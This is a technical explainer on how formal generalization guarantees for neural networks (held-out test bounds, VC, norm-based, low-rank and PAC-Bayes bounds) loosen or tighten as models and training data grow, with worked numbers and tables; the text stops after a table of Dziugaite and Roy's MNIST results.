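# How Formal Performance Guarantees for Neural Networks Loosen or Tighten as Models Grow

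## What a guarantee says and how its tightness is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the parameters until the network does well on a collection of examples. Users care how it will do on other inputs, and they usually find out by testing it on some. A formal guarantee, or certificate, is a proved statement that a particular trained network's error, loss or behaviour stays within a stated limit. It comes with the assumptions behind the proof and, where chance is involved, the probability that the statement is false.

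Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published one of the founding results on performance guarantees in 1971, well before modern deep learning. Much of the classical theory compares the number of training examples with the richness of the set of functions that training can produce. This approach has difficulty with large networks because their parameters often outnumber their independent training examples. Whether a guarantee remains useful as a network grows depends on where N, the number of parameters, appears in it and on what else grows with N.

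### Loss, error and chance

The loss measures how badly a network does on one example. For a classifier, it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats per token. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, put the training loss of a typical language model at around 2.

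The training error is the average loss over the training examples. The expected error is the average loss over everything the same source could produce, weighted by how likely each example is. Nobody can compute it directly because the source's distribution is unknown. The generalization gap is the expected error minus the training error. Many guarantees take the form "expected error ≤ training error + penalty", where the penalty is the hard part to derive.

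Most such proofs assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his framework, and the rest of the framework depends on it. Tokens in a text violate the assumption because each token depends on those before it. One remedy is to treat whole documents as the independent examples, but this leaves far fewer examples. Finzi and colleagues note that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

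Even an independent sample can be unrepresentative enough to produce a false bound. The failure probability δ limits the chance of drawing such a sample, so with δ = 0.01 that chance is at most 1%. This is not the chance that the network errs on a given input.

### Average, region and specified-distribution guarantees

Guarantees differ in the inputs they cover. An average-case guarantee bounds the expected error on new draws from the unknown distribution. Because the bound is computed from a random sample, it holds only with probability at least 1 − δ.

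A region guarantee covers every input in a stated set. A typical one states that the network gives the same label to all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. This set contains far more images than anyone could test, most of which no camera will ever produce. The basic version of the guarantee involves no probability. Formal verification is the main way to prove such guarantees.

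Average accuracy can also be bounded without sampling if the input distribution is fully specified. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, equally likely inputs, so the true accuracy is a finite average and a proof can establish a lower bound on it with certainty. No one has a full description of the input distribution for photographs or natural text.

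None of these statements implies the others. A classifier that is right on 99% of new photographs may still change its answer on almost any of them when someone alters a few pixels. A region proof around each of a hundred photographs doesn't cover a photograph of a different scene.

### Ways for a model to grow

"Larger models" can mean models with more parameters trained on the same data, or models with more parameters and proportionally more data. One can also compare models of different sizes by stopping each one's training when it reaches the same loss.

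Fixed proportion matters because of compute-optimal training. Training a language model takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model sees less text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split. They fitted the loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

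where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Minimizing this for a fixed budget C = 6ND makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). The two fitted exponents are close, so N and D both grow roughly as the square root of the budget and their ratio hardly moves. It comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, the model that gave the rule its popular name, has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

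Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that refitting under each reading left the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. On other data, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a steady ratio of 10 to 12. *Skaling* (2026) challenges the figure of 20 more seriously, because in its fits the best ratio falls slowly as compute rises. If that is right, each token has to support more parameters as models grow, which tends to loosen any guarantee that depends on N/D. However, the ratio on those data is still 20 to 40 when extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

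Developers often ignore the rule. The table *training tokens per parameter* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 39 for Llama 3.1-405B and 248 for Qwen2.5-72B. Small models are trained on many more tokens per parameter, because the extra training improves a model that is cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. This helps certification, since more tokens per parameter can only tighten the bounds that Finzi and colleagues derive.

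The path matters, for example, when a guarantee's penalty rises with the model's code length divided by D, the number of training tokens. The code length is the number of bits in a self-delimiting message from which a receiver can rebuild the model exactly. Suppose the code uses 4 bits per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens then has 0.2 bits of code per token. A model with a billion parameters trained on the same data has 2 bits per token, and its penalty is far larger. Training the larger model on 20 billion tokens brings the ratio back to 0.2. If models are compared at equal loss, the penalty grows more with model size than it does on fixed data, because a larger model typically reaches a given loss after fewer tokens, so the code gets longer while D shrinks.

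A different code can reverse the trend. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) made all three comparisons with a code that describes the training process instead of the final weights. At equal loss, this code became shorter as the parameter count rose by two orders of magnitude. With data fixed at 2 billion tokens, the resulting guarantee improved with model size, whereas one based on 4 bits per parameter was competitive only for small models. Whether guarantees loosen or tighten with scale therefore depends on both how the models grow and how their complexity is measured.

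### Tightness and cost

Tightness is how close the guaranteed value is to the true one. A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what anyone knows without looking at the model, such as an upper bound of 100% on error, or an upper bound on a language model's loss that is no lower than the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing. A bound can be non-vacuous and still loose. If a ten-way classifier errs 5% of the time, a proof that it errs at most 60% of the time shows that it beats guessing but is of little practical use.

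The guaranteed value and its tightness can move in opposite directions. Suppose a larger model lowers the training loss from 3.0 to 2.5 nats but raises the penalty from 0.5 to 0.8. The guaranteed loss improves from 3.5 to 3.3, but the guarantee is looser as measured by the penalty. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether guarantees get better with scale comes from confusing the guaranteed value with its tightness.

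A proof's tightness is separate from the amount of computation it needs. For the largest-of-four task, Gross and colleagues measure tightness as the certified accuracy divided by the true accuracy. At one extreme, a null proof needs no computation and certifies nothing. At the other, brute force runs the network on every possible input and is perfectly tight, but needs about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. In between, a proof that uses some knowledge of the network's internal workings needs about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%, compared with a true accuracy of 99.9%. Brute force stays perfectly tight as the problem grows, but it becomes infeasible because each additional number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64.

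### The held-out test bound

The simplest average-case guarantee takes m fresh examples that played no part in training or in choosing the network, and counts the errors. For a fixed network each example is like the toss of a biased coin, with the unknown expected error as the bias, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

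expected error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is √(4.605/20,000) = 0.0152, or about 1.5 percentage points. The formula does not include N, so the margin is the same for a network with a thousand parameters as for one with a trillion. This makes it the natural baseline for every more elaborate certificate.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound than necessary when errors are rare. Langford recommends the exact method, which finds the largest expected error at which the probability of observing so few errors is still at least δ. A network with expected error r makes no errors on m test examples with probability (1 − r)^m. Setting this equal to δ gives r = 1 − exp(−ln(1/δ)/m), the closed form in *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024). With no errors on the same 10,000 examples, the certified error is 0.046%. For cases in between, Langford gives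 a convenient approximation that is slightly looser than the exact calculation.

| Errors in 10,000 fresh examples | Hoeffding bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.5% | 11.1% (approximation) |
| 100 | 2.5% | 1.4% (approximation) |
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.046% (exact) |

*Bounds on the expected error at δ = 0.01, calculated from the formulas above and Langford's approximation.*

Even this certificate improves with scale in one sense. If larger models make fewer mistakes, the certified error falls, and with the sharper bounds the margin falls too. Langford calls the exact version "essentially, perfectly tight" because, for any classifier with a large enough true error, the bound fails in exactly a fraction δ of samples.

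Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss, but a language model's loss has no upper limit because the model can give the right token a probability near zero. The standard fix is to mix a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. With 10% uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens, the loss cannot exceed ln 500,000, or 13.1 nats. The margin from 10,000 fresh documents is then 13.1 × 0.0152, or 0.2 nats per token, which is modest compared with a loss of about 2.

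Even a certificate this tight and easy to obtain is not enough when rare failures matter. An error rate of 0.046% still permits about 4,600 failures in ten million uses, and the bound does not identify which inputs cause them. Certifying a rate of at most one failure in a million would take about 4.6 million fresh examples without an error. If an adversary searches for inputs that fail, the average error rate is irrelevant, and only a region guarantee helps.

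The bound also stops holding if the distribution changes. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify models that check another model's outputs for safety. Their guarantee requires the checked model's weights, decoding procedure and system prompt, and the mix of user prompts, to stay as they were during certification. Average-case bounds computed from training data share this weakness with bounds from held-out testing.

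Held-out testing also doesn't explain why a network generalizes. Lamb and colleagues compared fine-tuned adaptations whose code lengths differed by a factor of a thousand and found that those with similar observed errors had similar held-out bounds. This lack of explanation hardly matters to a user who only wants a numerical bound, but it is the main objection to using held-out testing as a theory of why large networks work.

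A held-out bound also requires setting aside data that could have been used for training. Practitioners typically reserve 10 to 35% of their examples for testing, according to *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025). This loss matters when labels are scarce. On two safety benchmarks with 792 and 1,344 training examples, Lamb and colleagues had to hold out around 10% before the held-out bound beat one computed from the full training set. On a benchmark with 28,984 examples, 1% was enough. For a language model with trillions of training tokens, 10,000 documents are almost none of the data, so scarcity is a much weaker argument against holding them out.

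A bound computed from the training examples needs no fresh data, but it must account for the network having been chosen using those same examples. The held-out calculation is valid only because the network was fixed before anyone looked at the test set. If a developer tries 1,000 candidate networks on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best, the bound must hold for all 1,000 at once. Dividing δ by 1,000 achieves this and widens the Hoeffding margin from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. Training similarly selects from every network that the parameters can express, and the size of that set depends on N.

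## Bounds from parameter counts and weight sizes

The correction for 1,000 candidate networks extends to every network an architecture can express. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, N parameters allow at most 2^(32N) different networks. Dividing δ by that number turns the Hoeffding margin into √((22.2N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), where n is the number of independent training examples. The margin falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 11N, so a network with a million parameters needs about 11 million examples before the bound rules out an error of 100%.

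This calculation is the simplest case of uniform convergence. A uniform convergence bound is a number ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the training error and the expected error differ by at most ε for every network in the class at once. The bound holds for whichever network training selects, so it can be proved without analysing the training algorithm. But ε must be large enough to cover the network with the largest gap between the two errors, even if training would never select that network.

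### VC dimension

Counting networks overstates the richness of a class, because many settings of the weights give the same labels to the same inputs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labellings instead. The VC dimension V of a class of two-way classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split a suitable set of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. A standard form of the resulting bound, for n ≥ V, is

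generalization gap ≤ √(2V ln(en/V) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The first term falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 5.4V.

For neural networks, V grows slightly faster than the parameter count. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) studies networks built from piecewise-linear units, such as the common ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. It shows that with N parameters and L layers (L here is depth, not loss), the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of NL log(N/L) and NL log N.

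For example, suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer has to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Guessing would give an error of about 50%. The table assumes that the VC dimension V equals the number of parameters N. This favors the bound, because V is typically at least N, according to *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017).

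| Hidden units | Parameters | Penalty if V = N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,573 | 50% |
| 10 | 7,861 | 90% |
| 100 | 78,601 | over 100% |

*VC penalty for 60,000 examples at δ = 0.01, calculated from the formula above.*

The bound is already vacuous with two hidden units. When the proved upper limit on V replaces N, all three penalties exceed 100%.

The VC penalty loosens as models become larger and deeper, even under compute-optimal training, where data grows in proportion to parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, and treating every token as an independent example, n/V is roughly 20/(L log N) up to a constant, which falls as L and N increase.

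A better proof could not remove this problem without making the bound less general. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a converse result indicating that generalization fails for at least some data distributions when V is too large relative to n. The VC bound covers those distributions as well as the ones that occur in practice.

### The random-label experiment

Rademacher complexity measures the capacity of a class on the inputs actually in the sample. Give each input xᵢ a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, find the function h in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average over the tosses:

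R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

The expected error is at most the training error plus 2R plus a small term for chance, where R measures how well the class of loss functions that the networks produce can fit random coin tosses. If the class can fit any coin tosses, R is as large as possible and the bound is trivial.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether ordinary networks can do this. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced the labels with random ones. A small version of the Inception image network, with 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones. The generalization gap therefore rose from 14 to 90 percentage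 points, although the architecture, number of parameters and training settings stayed the same. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

A bound computed only from the architecture and the number of examples must cover both CIFAR-10 runs, so it must be at least 90 points. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n inputs with d coordinates each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters.

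The experiment with random labels counts against the idea that training confines itself to a much simpler class than the architecture allows. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the effective class were simple, its generalization gap would be small, so the unavoidable test error on random labels would have shown up as training error too. Explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, doesn't account for the difference either. Removing the penalty changed Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 86.03% to 85.75%, and the network still fitted random labels when the penalty was used.

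The experiment does not rule out a bound that depends on the trained weights. The network that memorized random labels may have larger weights than the one that learned real categories, so such a bound could give it a larger penalty.

### Norms and margins

For linear predictors, a bound on the generalization gap can depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. If the weight vector has length at most M and every input has length at most B, the bound scales as MB/√n for n training examples.

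Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. Their bound uses the margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. It also uses each layer's spectral norm sᵢ, the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. For ReLU networks, and leaving out logarithmic factors and the term for chance, the bound has the form

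expected error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + B·R/(γ√n),

R = (s₁ s₂ ⋯ s_L) · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

This R is the network's spectral complexity, not the Rademacher complexity above. The quantity bᵢ is the sum, over the units in layer i, of the distance between each unit's incoming weights and a reference fixed in advance, such as zero or the initial weights.

The product of norms appears because the proof reduces infinitely many networks to a finite number by replacing each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite grid. Each replacement introduces a small error, which every later layer can multiply by up to its spectral norm. To keep the final error small, the grid must be finer by a factor of the product of those norms, and a finer grid contains more networks.

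This measure does separate real learning from memorization. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, another image network, on CIFAR-10, the margins divided by spectral complexity were clearly smaller with random labels than with true ones. Without that division, the margins looked similar.

Bounds based on norms can still depend strongly on model size. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms is about 1,000 for ten layers and about a million for twenty. Each added layer then requires four times as many examples to keep the bound from growing. The bound also depends on width, because bᵢ is a sum over units.

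Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, removed one source of this growth. Earlier proofs stripped off one layer at a time and paid a factor of 2 for each, giving 2^L. Golowich and colleagues moved these factors inside a logarithm, which left only √L:

penalty ∝ B √L (F₁ F₂ ⋯ F_L) / √n.

Here Fᵢ is the Frobenius norm of layer i, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. They also derived a version with no explicit dependence on depth or width, but it improves more slowly as n grows. This version is size-independent only if the product of norms stays bounded as the network grows, an assumption they call "quite restrictive in practice". If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2 or more, the product is again at least 2^L. Even a matrix that only copies h inputs to h outputs has a Frobenius norm of √h. Their lower bound shows that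 bounds of this kind, which cover a whole class of networks, cannot in general avoid the product.

Bounds that do not depend on network size can also require a very large number of examples. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer and spectral norms for the rest. For the simpler class on which this result builds, the number of examples needed for accuracy ε with norm limit B grows as 2 to the power B²/ε², up to logarithmic and constant factors in the exponent. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of 100.

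### A bound that falls with width

In practice, wider networks often generalize better even after they are large enough to fit the training data perfectly, but most norm bounds increase with width. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives a bound for two-layer ReLU networks that decreases with width, as the test error does.

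They measured two quantities for each hidden unit. A unit's capacity is the distance its incoming weights moved from their initial values, and its impact is the length of its outgoing weight vector. The main term in the bound sums capacity times impact over all h hidden units. In their experiments, both quantities shrank faster than 1/√h as the layer widened, so each product shrank faster than 1/h and the sum fell. Intuitively, a wide layer starts with so many random features that training needs to change each one only a little.

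A second term, √(h/n), grows with width, but it was small over the tested range, and another version of the theorem removes it for very wide networks. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the complete bound kept falling as networks grew to about 100 million parameters. The other norm bounds in the comparison eventually rose.

Although the bound tightens with size, it was still vacuous at every width. Its penalty scales as √(C/n), where C is the effective capacity and n is the number of training examples, and Neyshabur and colleagues report that C remained much larger than n. The bound also relies on the observation that the weights moved little during training, with no proof that this will happen in other cases.

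### Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample

Norm bounds can loosen with more data as well as with larger models. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on growing portions of MNIST. The test error fell as n^(−0.43). The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and two leading norm bounds, including the spectral one above, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data thus cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. These networks updated their weights after every example, and the bounds scaled better with larger batches.

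Nagarajan and Kolter argued that uniform convergence itself was at fault and constructed a linear classifier to prove it. Each input has a few signal coordinates and q noise coordinates, with q much larger than n. The label y is +1 or −1. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/n, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 32/q in each coordinate. Training starts from zero weights and adds y times the input for each example.

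1. After training, the signal weights are 2nu. The noise weights are the sum of the n training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.
2. On a fresh input, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the score. The noise contributes a random amount with variance of about 1,024n/q. With n = 1,000 and q of about a million, its standard deviation is 1, and the classifier errs about 0.003% of the time.
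3. On a training input, that input's own noise vector is part of the weights and has a squared length of about 32. The score is about 4 + 32 = 36 in the right direction.
4. Now reverse the noise in every training input and keep the signal and label. The score becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the entire reversed sample wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample was as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound must hold for the classifier on the reversed sample, where its error is 100% even though its expected error is nearly zero. The bound must therefore be close to 100%.

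Allowing the bound to fail with probability δ does not avoid this problem. A uniform bound may exclude a fraction δ of samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all samples, neither the sample nor its reversed version is excluded. Restricting the bound to a smaller class of classifiers doesn't help either, because the argument uses only classifiers that training produces, all of which have tiny test errors.

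They found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

How much this rules out is open to dispute. In the counterexample, the sample error is far above the expected error, which is harmless if the goal is an upper bound on expected error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result would not rule out a purely one-sided bound, but they argue that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes bounds, are effectively two-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023),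 Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues object that the theorem covers only uniform-convergence bounds, for a linear classifier and a particular kind of distribution.

The counterexample also appears to conflict with classical theory, in which uniform convergence is necessary for learning. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) resolves this by distinguishing the classical result, which concerns learnability in general, from the counterexample, which concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

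The example is less discouraging for certification than for explanation, because setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with very few parameters, a small test error and a non-vacuous bound. A user who needs a certificate can deploy that classifier instead. Compression bounds rely on a similar replacement.

### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 proposed measures of generalization on over 10,000 convolutional networks and found some promising and others surprisingly poor. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applied a stricter test to 24 measures and found that each had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization.

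Gastpar and colleagues proved that part of this failure is unavoidable. They considered estimates of expected error that use only the training sample, the trained network and the class it came from. If the VC dimension is at least 2n, every such estimate is wrong by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of combinations of algorithm and distribution.

A simple example shows where the 1/8 comes from. Suppose there are 2n equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and the sample contains half of them with their labels. A network fits that half perfectly. If the remaining labels all agree with the network, its error is 0. If they are coin tosses, the network is wrong on about half of the remaining inputs, or a quarter of the total. The sample and the network are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the error based on them must be off by at least 1/8 in one case.

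Taking the training algorithm into account only partly helps. Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns certain rich sets of functions well, no bound for it can be tight for every distribution. A tight bound needs assumptions about the algorithm and the data together.

The paper acknowledges debate over which published bounds the theorem covers. The theorem doesn't cover held-out testing, which uses additional data. It also permits a bound that is valid everywhere but tight only for some networks, for example those that are simple by a standard chosen in advance. PAC-Bayes bounds take this approach.

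### Low-rank networks

Recent work on uniform bounds tries to exploit structure that training tends to produce. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a penalty that depends on the particular trained network and its data, and reports tight guarantees for fully connected networks whose learned features meet certain checkable spectral conditions. Older norm bounds have not improved, and *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes uniform-convergence bounds as "vacuous at practical scale".

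*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) gives the clearest change in how the bounds depend on size. Training often leaves deep networks with weight matrices of approximately low rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of what each matrix does. A matrix of width h and rank r takes only about 2hr numbers to describe, compared with h² in general. For a network of depth L, the paper proves that the number of examples needed grows as h·r·L², up to logarithmic factors, whereas a plain parameter count gives h²·L². With a width of 4,096 and a rank of 64, the first expression is 64 times smaller than the second.

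Real weight matrices are rarely of exactly low rank, so the theorem also allows many small but nonzero directions. This brings the product of spectral norms back into the bound, though with an exponent that can be less than 1. The user can choose the best balance for each layer after training.

At fixed depth and rank, the required data grows with the width h, or roughly as √N. On a fixed training set, the penalty still rises as the network widens, but more slowly than with an ordinary parameter count. If data grows in proportion to N, the penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√h, so in principle this bound tightens with scale, provided the rank stays nearly constant. If rank rises in proportion to width, the bound scales like an ordinary parameter count and improves on it only by a constant factor.

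## PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with noisy weights

A PAC-Bayes bound gives a smaller penalty to networks that seemed likely before anyone saw the data, whereas a uniform convergence bound gives every network in a class the same penalty. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees that hold with probability at least 1 − δ.) The PAC-Bayes bound applies to a distribution over networks instead of a single network. One fixes a prior distribution P before seeing the sample and chooses a posterior distribution Q afterwards by any method, which need not be Bayes' rule. To make a prediction, one draws a fresh set of weights from Q and runs that network. In practice, Q is usually a trained network with random noise added to its weights.

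### The theorem and its proof

Let r̂ be the training error and r the expected error, each averaged over networks drawn from Q. David McAllester's classic form of the theorem, with constants that later authors improved, states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

r ≤ r̂ + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average over Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's. It is zero when Q equals P. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the other logarithm in the bound is only 9.2, so a KL of 6,000 nats gives a margin of √(6,009/120,000), or 0.22. A KL of 120,000 nats gives a margin of 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

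A tighter version measures the gap between r̂ and r with the KL divergence between two biased coins, kl(r̂‖r) = r̂ ln(r̂/r) + (1 − r̂) ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − r)):

kl(r̂‖r) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The certified error is the largest r that satisfies this inequality, which can be found numerically. McAllester's form follows because kl(r̂‖r) is at least 2(r − r̂)², but using this simpler expression loosens the bound considerably when errors are rare. With a KL of 6,000 nats and a training error of 3%, McAllester's form gives a certified error of 25.4%, and the kl form gives 17.1%.

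The proof of the kl form has four steps.

1. Take any one network, chosen in advance. Its training error is close to its expected error on most samples. More precisely, the average of exp(n·kl(r̂‖r)) over all possible samples is at most 2√n.
2. Now draw the network from P. Since P does not depend on the sample, the average over both is still at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, the average over P alone exceeds 2√n/δ for at most a fraction δ of samples.
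3. Switch from P to Q. For any function f of the network, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P (the Donsker–Varadhan inequality). Setting f = n·kl(r̂‖r) limits its average under Q to KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).
4. Because kl is convex, the kl between the averaged errors is no larger than the average kl. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

Q appears only in the third step, where the KL divergence is the penalty for choosing Q after seeing the data. The parameter count does not appear anywhere.

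The earlier correction for 1,000 candidate networks is a special case of the KL term. If P gives each candidate a probability of 1/1,000 and Q puts all its probability on the chosen one, the KL is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With an uneven prior, such as one that favours networks with short codes, the KL is smaller for some choices than for others. With real-valued weights, however, a smooth prior gives zero probability to any exact setting, so the KL is infinite if Q puts all its probability on one setting. Adding noise to the weights makes the KL finite.

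### Distance moved and noise tolerated

Suppose the prior is Gaussian noise of variance σ² around the initial weights w₀, and the posterior is noise of the same variance around the trained weights w. At any point v, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is (|v − w₀|² − |v − w|²)/2σ². When v comes from the posterior, the first square averages |w − w₀|² + Nσ² and the second averages Nσ². The terms in N cancel, which leaves

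KL(Q‖P) = |w − w₀|² / 2σ².

The KL divergence is the squared distance that training moved the weights, divided by twice the noise variance. If the weights move a distance of 10 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, the KL divergence is 5,000 nats, whether the network has a million parameters or a billion. More noise lowers the KL divergence but raises the training error of the noisy network. The bound is therefore tightest for "flat" solutions, which are surrounded by weights that work nearly as well.

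The KL again depends directly on the number of parameters N if the prior and posterior variances differ. When the posterior variance is ρ times the prior variance, the KL gains a term (N/2)(ρ − 1 − ln ρ). This term explains some very large figures in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026). The paper's baseline gives every weight a prior variance of 1, although a trained network with 4.2 million parameters tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.048. The mismatch adds about 2.5 nats per parameter, or 10.7 million nats in total, and accounts for nearly all of a reported bound of 947%. Reducing the prior variance to match the posterior would remove this term, but it would also increase the KL for any given distance between the prior and posterior means.

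### What happens as width grows

How the KL scales therefore depends on how far the weights move and how much noise the network can tolerate. In a fully connected network of fixed depth with h units in each hidden layer, N grows as h². Each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of h outputs. If each output stays about the same size as h grows, independent weight noise of variance σ² adds noise of variance proportional to hσ² to that sum. If the network can tolerate only a fixed amount of noise in the sum, σ² must shrink as 1/h.

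| Movement of the weights | Tolerated noise variance | KL | Margin, fixed data | Margin, data growing with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight moves by a fixed fraction of its initial size, about 1/√h | 1/h | h² | h | constant |
| Total distance stays fixed | 1/h | h | √h | 1/√h |
| Total distance stays fixed | constant | constant | constant | 1/h |

*Growth with width h, up to constant factors, calculated from the Gaussian formula and McAllester's form.*

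The last column is optimistic because it assumes that weights move no further when there is more data. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, weight norms grew with the training set, so this assumption may be wrong.

There is little evidence on how noise tolerance changes as networks grow. Vashishtha argues that it must shrink as h^−(L−1) in a network with L layers of width h, but the derivation assumes spectral norms near 1, and a product of such norms would not grow with width. In Vashishtha's measurements, five networks with between 102,000 and 4.2 million parameters all tolerated weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.048 before losing 3% of their accuracy. The networks differ in architecture as well as size, so the measurements do not isolate the effect of width.

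### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy measured the KL directly in 2017, in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They first trained each network normally until it made almost no training errors. From there, they used gradient descent to adjust the mean and noise variance of every weight to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was a Gaussian centered on the random initial weights, which gave much better bounds than one centered on zero. They chose the prior's variance from a fixed grid after training, which added a small penalty to the bound.

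| Hidden layers | Parameters | KL (nats) | Certified error | Test error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 17.0% | 3.4% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 18.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 20.1% | 3.2% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% |

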